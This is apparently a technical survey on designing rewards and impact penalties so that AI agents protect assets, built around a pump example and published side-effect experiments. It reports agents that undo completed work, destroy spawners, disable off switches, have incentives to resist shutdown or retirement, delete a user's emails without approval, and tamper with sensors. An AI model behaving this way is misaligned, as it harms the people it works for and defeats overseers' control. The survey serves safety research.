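In the simplest version of the example, the pump is neglected, guarded or gone. The agent can move freely between neglecting and guarding the pump, but it can't bring the pump back once it is gone. With neglect as the baseline and no discounting of reachability, guarding has a deviation of 0 on both reachability measures. Both measures penalize scrapping the pump, without the designer having to specify that pumps matter. Scrapping has an unreachability of 1 and a relative reachability penalty of 2/3, because two of the three states can no longer be reached.

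Whether this protects the pump depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and the baseline. Suppose the designer adds relative reachability to the original condition penalty, at γ = 0.95. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the added penalty is 2λ/3 at every step after the agent scraps the pump, or 13.3λ in total. Guarding, with a return of −6, beats scrapping if λ is above 0.3. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, because from the second step on, doing nothing would also leave the agent without a pump. Guarding then beats scrapping only if λ is above 6, or above 42 at γ = 0.99. A one-time penalty for change has the same weakness as any other one-time removal penalty.

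An impact measure also can't replace the condition penalty, because without that penalty the agent would go back to neglecting the pump.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In one of the small grid environments that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent isn't penalized for moving. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and leave it alone.

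Simple learning agents trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. Each penalty was tested at eight weights between 0.1 and 300, and the results use the weight that gave the best behaviour. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for the unwanted behaviour.

Agents without a penalty scored 0.98, while agents with an inaction baseline and a penalty based on discounted reachability scored 0. The penalized agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. None of the eight penalty weights gave a better score.

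| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | vase kept | vase broken | vase kept |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | vase kept | vase kept | vase kept |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | vase kept | vase broken | vase kept |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | vase kept | vase broken | vase kept |
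| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | vase kept | vase kept | vase kept |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | vase kept | vase broken | vase kept |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | vase kept | mixed | vase kept |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | vase kept | vase broken | vase kept |

If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so the inaction baseline soon contains a broken vase. An agent that has saved the vase is then penalized at every step for differing from the baseline. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break. It keeps the reward of 50 it has already received, and no other part of the reward is higher when the vase is intact. Undoing a good result to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

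The differences within the inaction column follow from the formulas. Suppose the agent needs five steps to put the vase back and let it break. With γ_r = 0.99, as in the experiment, the reachability of a state with a broken vase falls from 1 to about 0.95. The agent is in effect penalized because breakage is further away. Without discounting, it can still reach those states eventually, so a formula that counts only losses gives no penalty to offset. If gains count as well, the rescue is a deviation, because an intact vase makes states available that the baseline has lost. The mixed result for attainable utility surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who attributed it to incomplete learning.

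*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) found the same behaviour in agents that planned ahead with a perfect model of a similar environment, so it doesn't come from mistakes in trial-and-error learning. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an agent penalised for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing might restore that default outcome after finishing its task.

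So a penalty meant to prevent damage did teach agents to destroy something, but the mechanism differs from the pump's. The pump penalty stops because there is no pump left to score, while the vase penalty stops because the broken vase, which is still scored, matches the baseline. The designer has to change the baseline or the deviation measure, since there is no missing-asset value to correct. The agents also left the vase in no worse condition than if they had never acted, whereas an agent that scraps the pump destroys something that would have survived. Krakovna and colleagues designed the environment to expose offsetting, so it doesn't show how often offsetting would occur elsewhere.

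### Comparing one step at a time

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because any penalty for a change applies only once, in the step when the agent makes it. The agent may get a penalty for taking the vase off the belt, but it also gets the reward of 50. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe and brings no penalty, while putting the vase back would be a new change.

This creates a problem with delayed damage. Just after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, doing nothing in the last step would not have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

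The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the simulation that starts from the actual state. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, which misses any damage after that. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps, giving the k-th step a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If the vase breaks two steps later, the weights from that step on add up to γ², so at γ = 0.95 the penalty is about 90% of the penalty for breaking the vase at once.

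Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent a delayed effect of its own action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't recover the penalty, because once the door is open a broken vase is the default, so the agent leaves it open and goes to the shop. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had stayed at home.

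Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why neither baseline handles both cases. The agent should close the door, which it opened only as a means to its task, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because that undoes the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

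The 2020 paper proposes using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. An agent that earned a reward of 50 for every step the vase stayed safe would have no reason to break it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections and regard the problem as unsolved. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Second, many tasks have no point at which they are complete. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

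### The sushi and the box

A starting-state baseline avoids offsetting in the vase experiment, but it can make an agent stop changes that people want. In the sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, and it can reach it just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

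Agents without a penalty scored 0.8, since they had no reason to prefer either route. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they interfered by taking the sushi away. Once someone has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent. All the agents whose penalty used an inaction or stepwise baseline came close to the best score.

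Unreachability with a starting-state baseline did not cause interference either, but only because the agent could never return to the exact starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choices.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the added term remains. If some policy then scores higher than a default policy such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In deterministic environments, the paper's own method passes this test and gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The method rewards the agent for how quickly it could complete possible future tasks, but limits the credit for each task to what the default policy would have left possible. If a task would take n steps from the actual state and n′ from the baseline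 state, the credit is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′.

In a plant, an agent with a starting-state baseline might stop a crew from dismantling the old solvent tank that its owner wants gone.

The third experiment used the box environment from Leike and colleagues, in which the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and a longer one leaves it movable. With every baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route and scored close to 1. Agents penalized using unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as agents with no penalty. Even on the longer route, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore get the maximum unreachability penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

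An agent with this measure has no reason to spare anything after its first irreversible act. If it has already scrapped one of ten pumps, the measure does not protect the other nine.

Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but it doesn't count each vase equally. Suppose the only possible change in a room is that a vase breaks, and nobody can repair it. The first breakage puts half of all states out of reach, the second another quarter and the third another eighth. With ten vases, breaking the last one adds only about 0.001 to the deviation. A designer who values each vase equally would need a different average, such as one that gives larger weights to the states that matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from people.

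### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues turned attainable utility into a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer first picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent learns, for each goal i, the highest return Q_i(s, a) that it could still earn after taking action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

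The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the program divides it by a scale:

scale = sum over i of Q_i(s, nothing)

Finally, the agent receives

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Here is how this works for scrapping the pump, with three invented goals that each pay 1 for every step on which they hold:

| Auxiliary goal | Best return after doing nothing now | Best return after scrapping now |
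|---|---|---|
| A pump is running | 20 | 0 |
| The pump's corner is empty | 19 | 20 |
| The lights are on | 20 | 20 |

The penalty is 20 + 1 + 0 = 21 and the scale is 59, so the agent loses 0.36λ. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 tests, the loss is 0.24. If the original condition penalty stays in the reward, scrapping totals −2.24, which is still better than −6 for guarding. λ would have to be above 11 for guarding to score higher, because AUP uses a stepwise comparison and penalizes the agent only once.

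The formula counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. After a shutdown, the agent can no longer earn anything on any goal, so disabling the switch would raise its attainable returns. A formula that counted only losses would not penalize that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. In each, the agent had to complete a task without a particular side effect: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Agents that planned with a model and used full AUP passed all five. Each change to the design caused a failure. The agent put the vase back when the baseline was inaction, stopped the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. An AUP agent that learned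 without a model also disabled the switch, because it couldn't predict the shutdown without rollouts.

The auxiliary goals were random rather than chosen to match the hidden side effect, but five were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that damage tends to make many goals harder for the agent to achieve.

### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Between these are fragile green patterns that earn it nothing. The program scores side effects by comparing the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

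Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty, a charge of λ for every cell that differed from its original state, with a refund when the agent restored it. On levels with spawners where the task was to remove patterns, the penalty had a striking effect:

| λ | Share of task completed | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
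| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agents without a penalty had barely touched the yellow patterns. With a penalty weight of 0.5, agents destroyed most of them. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty encourages an agent to remove newly generated cells, and that the agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them keep producing cells.

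This case resembles the pump more closely than the vase experiment does. Destroying a spawner changes one cell, while leaving it in place brings repeated penalties. The agents were also neural networks on randomly generated levels that nobody had designed to expose this fault. However, the table measures disrupted patterns, not destroyed spawners. The agents had less reason to destroy spawners when their task was to build patterns. In that task, yellow disruption stayed near 0.1 until the penalty was so high that the agents did almost nothing.

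AUP did better. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

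| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Agents trained with a starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of the three tasks without spawners, but earned less reward. On the levels with spawners, they usually earned none. The higher reward under AUP was unexpected, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the AUP penalty also helps the agent learn, as a shaping reward would. They tested the agents on the training levels, and results varied with the set of levels. The side-effect score covers only green cells, so it doesn't show whether AUP agents destroyed the spawners.

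Finding a good penalty weight, λ, is hard. AUP agents became more cautious when the final λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values they stopped moving. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a search over penalty weights in SafeLife. In pattern building, every trained agent had a lower combined score than one that did nothing. In pattern removal, side effects hardly changed until λ reached about 0.35. Performance then collapsed, and side effects fell towards zero only after that. The combined score counts side effects heavily, so a different formula might rank the agents above one that did nothing, but it wouldn't remove the sudden collapse in performance.

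### Language models as judges

Learning the best return for every auxiliary goal is impractical for an agent that works through text. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison but replaces the returns with scores from other models. The penalty is the sum of |q_i(a) − q_i(a0)| over all the models, where q_i(a) is the i-th model's score for action a and a0 is a cautious default action.

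They also adjust the weight during use. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of violations the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight responds to violations much as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method responds to costs. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, provided that the default action is always safe and every other action has a penalty above zero.

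They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the options for one concern, such as harm or honesty. These are the results for two games:

| Setting | Violations, first game | Reward, first game | Violations, second game | Reward, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
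| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

The method kept violations near the target in both games. A loose target did not reduce the reward in the first game but cut it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 also judged what counted as a violation, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

Overman and Bayati compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 22.5%, the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, while ordinary AUP, with its weight fixed at λ = 0.2, earned 62. In a sample winter run, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row although there were few animals to harm.

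Like a budget on expected cost, a guarantee about averages gives little protection to an irreplaceable asset. Overman and Bayati write that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It is also less general than AUP, because an action that destroys a pump has a high penalty only if at least one judge detects the damage and scores it as bad.

### When doing nothing is harmful

Most of these methods treat inaction as safe, which is wrong for an agent whose job is to keep something going. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley note that a stepwise baseline might even make letting go of the wheel the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues describe a subtler problem on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car,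 so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself.

The fragile pump, which breaks down after 17 steps of neglect, has the same problem. With either inaction baseline, the agent gets no penalty for letting the pump break, because it would break by default. With the plain inaction baseline, the agent can even be penalized for maintaining it. That baseline has no working pump from the eighteenth step on, so an agent that has kept its pump running is in the same position as the agent that saved the vase. If the penalty discounts reachability or counts gains, the agent has a reason to break the pump.

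The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues defends the inaction baseline by arguing that bad default outcomes aren't side effects of the agent's actions, since the agent doesn't cause them. That is reasonable for a robot crossing a room, but a caretaker's job is to change the default outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that this literature uses the baseline to measure and limit change, not to judge how well an agent has done.

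A starting-state baseline would protect the fragile pump. If the designer adds undiscounted relative reachability to the original penalties, guarding the pump scores higher than neglecting it at any λ above about 0.03, and higher than scrapping it above 0.3. But if the pump is bound to fail, the agent is still penalized after it fails. The agent also has a reason to stop the owner from retiring the pump.

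The stepwise baseline with rollouts is fairer to an agent whose pump will soon fail anyway. Suppose the pump will fail in 10 steps whatever the agent does. The two simulations then differ only for those 10 steps, so scrapping the pump now incurs about 40% of the penalty for scrapping a durable one. The agent is penalized only for the working time it takes away from the pump, but it still gets no credit for looking after the pump until it fails.

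Another option is to use a policy of good care as the baseline instead of inaction. Lindner and colleagues suggest designing a safe baseline from expert knowledge, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. For the pump, the program would simulate a competent crew from the start. It would penalize the agent if the agent's pump broke while the crew's was still running, but not if the crew's had worn out too. This comparison distinguishes wear from neglect, which a budget on total harm could not do. The designer needs a sound model of how long a well-kept pump lasts. The deviation measure should also be undiscounted and count only losses, or an agent that outdoes the crew will have a reason to break its pump.

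Some recent methods already use a reference other than inaction. Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the default, since the games have no option to do nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate that compares each action with a reference action, such as one from an existing policy. By contrast, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only effects that the agent estimates to be negative.

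Comparison with inaction also works poorly where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such an environment almost any action leads to a very different future from doing nothing. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one permits real damage as well as harmless changes. A better predictor makes this worse because it detects more differences.

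### Choosing the goals and computing the penalty

AUP protects an asset only if losing it changes the agent's returns on the auxiliary goals. If the pump table contained only the goal about the lights, AUP would not penalize scrapping the pump. Random goals worked well on small grids but less consistently in SafeLife, where one goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite from their earlier tests. When they replaced the trained compression network with a random formula, most of the benefit disappeared on levels without spawners, but side effects still fell by 48% on levels with spawners.

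*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. A neighbour's pump that the agent cannot use may add nothing to those options, however much the neighbour needs it. The designer could add goals from the neighbour's point of view, but would then have to know whom the agent might affect, and the method would no longer work without a list.

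Relative reachability avoids having to choose goals by counting every state, but this takes a great deal of computation. Twenty vases that can each be whole or broken give about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is feasible only in small grids, and they suggest using a sample of representative states instead. They also relied on a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

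AUP needs only one set of estimates for each auxiliary goal. In Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, each AUP run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours without a penalty. The AUP runs used a single auxiliary goal, and each further goal needed another million training steps.

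## Paying for existence and charging for destruction

A designer can also give the pump's existence its own value in the reward. The agent could receive a reward at every step while the pump exists, a penalty at every step while it is missing, or a single penalty for destroying it. Any of these can make guarding the pump more rewarding than scrapping it, but they fail under different conditions.

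### Payments and charges at every step

At γ = 0.95, a payment of b per step while the pump exists raises the return for guarding to −6 + 20b and leaves the return for scrapping at −2, so guarding is better if b is above 0.2. A charge of m per step while the pump is missing lowers the return for scrapping to −2 − 20m, which is worse than −6 if m is above 0.2. The thresholds match because paying the agent while the pump exists is the same as paying it at every step and charging it the same amount while the pump is missing. The payment at every step adds the same amount to the return for every choice, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

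In the symbols used earlier, the payment or charge has to exceed c − (1 − γ)K. For the pump, this threshold is 0.2 at γ = 0.95 and 0.28 at γ = 0.99, and it never rises above 0.3, the cost per step of guarding. A rate of 0.3 therefore works at any discount factor, provided that removal costs something. A rate of 0.25 is riskier because it can fail when removal costs too little. At γ = 0.95, if the agent could roll the pump into the river for nothing, the charge would total only 5, while guarding would cost 6.

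The table gives returns at γ = 0.95:

| Repair | Neglect | Guard | Scrap, task continues | Scrap, episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Payment of 0.3 per step while the pump exists | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Charge of 0.3 per step while it is missing | −10 | −6 | −8 | −2.3 |
| Single charge of 5 for scrapping | −10 | −6 | −7 | −7 |

The payment and the charge stop being equivalent when scrapping ends the episode, because the agent then loses all future payments but is charged only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) avoids this by treating every unsafe state as permanent and subtracting a charge C at each step spent there. C must be large enough that the best possible rewards before reaching an unsafe state, plus the charges afterward, total less than the worst possible rewards for staying safe forever. The pump's worst ordinary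 reward is −0.5 per step, so any C above 0.5 would meet this condition for immediate scrapping. A smaller C would be enough for the pump, because the condition covers even an agent that keeps the pump but treats it as badly as possible.

Payments above 0.3 per step make the return for guarding positive, which gives the agent the incentive described earlier to resist shutdown.

OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. When OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it had not reverted them by the end. The reward depends on whether the asset, here the user's edits, survives, so the model can't improve its score by deleting the edits.

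### A single charge for destruction

A single charge has to exceed what the agent saves by destroying the pump, which is c/(1 − γ) − K. This saving is 4 at γ = 0.95 and 28 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The charge of 5 in the table would not deter the agent at γ = 0.99, where scrapping would total −7 and guarding −30.

*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that keeps an agent out of an unsafe final state. In one of its examples, an agent penalized by 1 for entering the unsafe state goes straight there to avoid the penalties for extra steps. With a penalty above 2, it takes the safe route. The penalty needed also depends on the size of the environment, since the safe route can take more steps in a larger one.

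*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that if there is a limit on how long a failure can take to arrive, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and is also the best policy under the corresponding constraint. But this threshold can be very large if the agent is short-sighted and the failure comes late. Suppose a shortcut saves the agent 1 now and ruins the pump 50 steps later. Ignoring other penalties, the penalty for ruining the pump has to be above 13 at γ = 0.95 and about 70,000 at γ = 0.80. A designer can't just choose a huge number, because the Road Runner agents described earlier sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly despite a very large penalty for dying.

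The designer also has to decide what triggers the charge. If only scrapping triggers it, the agent can still lose the fragile pump through neglect at no extra charge. If the charge of 5 applies however the agent loses the pump, the value of neglect falls from −5.8 to about −7.9, and the agent does better by guarding the pump. A payment for existence covers both scrapping and neglect without a special rule.

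### Penalizing destructive acts

Penalizing the act can still be useful, because a program can often recognize a destructive command more easily than it can judge the state of everything the command might affect. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained language-model agents with such a penalty. A program with fixed rules checks each action against the state just before it. The program subtracts a penalty if the action breaks a rule and can add a credit if the action does something a rule requires. A separate reward depends on whether the agent completes its task. The program applies the penalty when the agent acts, so the agent can't avoid it by making the asset disappear.

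One test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. The rules penalized commands that would, for example, delete a whole directory or drop a database. Li and Shi trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times with each reward:

| Reward | Tasks completed | Violations per episode | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 12.2% | 3.71 | about 4 |
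| Outcome and penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. With the penalty, the agents took about three times as many productive actions and broke far fewer rules, so it did not make them passive. But the model could rarely do these tasks. Li and Shi acknowledge that someone still has to repeat the test with a highly capable model, which might often find destructive shortcuts that work. On simpler simulated tasks, where success was common, agents rewarded only for the outcome broke the rules in nearly every episode. The penalty brought violations close to zero, and success stayed high.

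Li and Shi give four rules for designing such penalties:

- Penalize specific acts that a program can check, not a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
- Make sure the agent tries the correct alternative early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and choose targets that it can't fake.

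Breaking the second rule leads to what they call the inaction trap. They trained a larger model to prove theorems with a penalty for every failed proof step and no reward for a finished proof. In all three runs, success fell to almost zero, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a reward for progress fixed the problem in only one run in three. Similarly, in a simulated airline's customer service, an agent that had to confirm before making risky calls stopped making them.

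The fourth rule is to avoid using another model as the judge. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rule with a model that caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Agents trained with the fixed rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode, compared with 0.94 for those trained with the judge. The fixed-rule agents also completed 33% of tasks, while the others completed none, but this second result is weak. There were only three runs, and one that completed every task and two that completed none would produce the same average and the reported standard deviation of 0.47.

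The pump has an inaction trap too, since an agent penalized only for scrapping the pump does best by neglecting it. Li and Shi's first rule also suits a caretaker poorly, because a caretaker can destroy something by leaving it alone. A credit for each act of maintenance would help with the fragile pump, but the agent might then oil a pump that doesn't need it.

### Acts that no rule covers

Li and Shi chose their rules by hand and say that finding such rules automatically is an open problem. In one set of file-handling tasks, they replaced the handwritten rules with three general ones, based on error codes and on whether each tool observes, changes or checks something. Agents learned roughly as efficiently with the general rules as with the handwritten ones. This approach works when each tool does one kind of thing, which isn't true of a command line because it can do almost anything.

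*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) encounters this difficulty in its review of nine reported incidents. In one, an agent deleted a safety director's emails without her approval. A record of the agent's actions could identify every unapproved deletion if the agent used a dedicated deletion tool. If it used a shell command, the record could identify only the unapproved command, not the emails deleted.

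Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, names the general problem. If a designer penalizes an unwanted strategy X, the next-best strategy may be a very similar X′ that the penalty doesn't cover. An agent penalized 5 for scrapping the pump might instead sell it or run it dry until the motor burns out. Any unlisted method beats guarding if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 6 in total.

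*Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts this when the agent searches for ways to reach a goal, the environment offers too many alternatives for anyone to list, and the designer can't specify exactly what is valuable. The second condition holds for an agent with command-line access, but not for tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square, or for the pump example, which has only three choices. The article recommends listing permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones.

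But lists of permitted actions can be too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had a rule permitting any shell command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. Anthropic built an automatic checker that ignores such rules. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker judges what an action would do, not how the command is worded. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the checker examines the program.

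A designer who penalizes an agent for a missing pump has to test whether the pump still exists, but doesn't have to list the ways it could be lost.

### When the pump counts as still existing

Suppose the agent moves the pump out of range of every sensor. If the program counts an unseen pump as existing, the agent can wheel it away, scrap it and keep collecting the reward. If the program counts it as missing, the agent is charged for every step the pump spends in a repair shop. A charge of 0.3 per step is no more than the agent loses by guarding the pump. If the designer set the charge at 3, the agent might never send the pump for repair.

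More sensors help only up to a point. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

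Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but doubt that these would stop a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They would prefer to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" But people can check the answers only in simple cases, and a system that gets all of those right might still answer wrongly when tampering is too subtle for people to detect.

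Even with perfect sensors, it can be unclear whether an asset has been destroyed. Philosophers distinguish changes that an object survives from changes that destroy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives Aristotle's version, in which a painted house is still the same house but a house burned to ashes is gone. A dismantled pump is harder to classify, because all its parts may be in labelled boxes but they can't move water.

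One way to deal with such cases is to ask "the same what?" Some philosophers hold that two descriptions can refer to the same thing only if it is the same thing of some kind, such as the same statue. Each kind comes with a criterion of identity, a test for whether an earlier member of the kind is the same as a later one. A person can stop being a child without ceasing to exist, and the designer could treat "working pump" like "child", as a kind that a thing can leave without ceasing to exist. The metal in the boxed pump still exists, but the agent loses its payment if it hasn't reassembled the pump by a deadline.

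If the agent can replace the pump, the designer must decide whether they want this particular pump or any pump that does the job. An equally good replacement is usually fine for plant equipment, but not for a family heirloom. A program that checks only for "a pump" can also reward a bad replacement. Suppose the agent scraps the pump worth 10 and installs one worth 1. With a 5% chance of a flood at each step, the new pump's risk penalty is only 0.05 per step even without sandbags, or 1 in total. Subtracting another 2 for labour and 1 for the new pump gives a return of −4, which is better than −6 for guarding the old one. A reward of 0.3 per step for having a pump doesn't change this, since the agent receives it either way. A reward of 0.03 per step for each unit of the pump's value makes guarding the old pump better, because it adds 6 to the return for the old pump and only 0.6 for the new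 one.

A stricter test, such as requiring the original parts, penalizes ordinary maintenance. A pump repaired one part at a time, like the ship of Theseus, eventually counts as missing. If the program instead accepts any pump that has changed only a little since the last check, the agent can swap in cheap parts one at a time. Comparing the pump's current value with its original value catches this without forbidding repairs.

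In Thomas Hobbes's version of the Ship of Theseus, a second ship is built from the discarded planks, so both ships have some claim to be the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related cases, called fission, in which one thing seems to become two. This is rare for pumps, but an agent can copy a database in seconds. If the program treats each copy as the original and gives the full reward for it, the agent can double its reward by copying the database. Backups are useful, but the designer can reward them separately or split one fixed reward between the copies.

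Some questions of identity may have no definite answer. The encyclopedia's example is a club that gradually changes its rules, members and location. A reward function has to return a number anyway, so the designer should base the test of identity on why the asset matters.

### Extra pumps, unused pumps and old pumps

Databases aren't the only assets an agent might multiply. If the designer pays for every pump, the agent may buy more. Suppose a new pump costs 10 and a stored one carries no condition penalty. These are the limits on a payment that protects the original pump without making extra ones profitable:

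| γ | Minimum to protect the original | Maximum if extra pumps are guarded | Maximum if extra pumps are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At γ = 0.99, every payment high enough to protect the old pump also gives the agent a reason to fill a storeroom with new ones. A charge for each pump missing from a fixed list avoids this, because the agent gains nothing from extra pumps. The designer could also cap the total payment.

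Neither change keeps the original pump in use. The agent could seal it in a dry crate, where it exists in perfect condition and delivers no water. If crating the pump has a reward of −1 and ends the condition penalty, it totals −1 before any reward for existence, compared with −6 for guarding the pump. The reward for existence is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. A reward of more than 0.25 per step for delivering water would make guarding better than either crating or scrapping. If the pump matters only for its water, rewarding water delivery is simpler than rewarding the pump's existence.

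The agent may also keep a pump too long. Even a guarded pump becomes more dangerous as it ages. With a charge of m per step for a missing pump, the agent scraps the old one only when keeping it loses more than m + 0.1 in reward per step at γ = 0.95. That threshold is 0.4 if m is 0.3, but 2.1 if the designer has set m at 2 to be safe. The charge should therefore reflect what the pump is worth to its owner, not just exceed the minimum that prevents scrapping. The tank of toxic solvent has zero or negative value to its owner.

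An agent rewarded for keeping the pump also has a reason to stop its owner from retiring it. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of interference. If the designer cancels the charge once the owner agrees to retirement, the agent instead gains by persuading the owner to agree. Charging the agent 0.3 per step after an approved retirement avoids both problems, because the agent then loses the same amount whether or not the owner keeps the pump, apart from any labour.

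### Asking a person first

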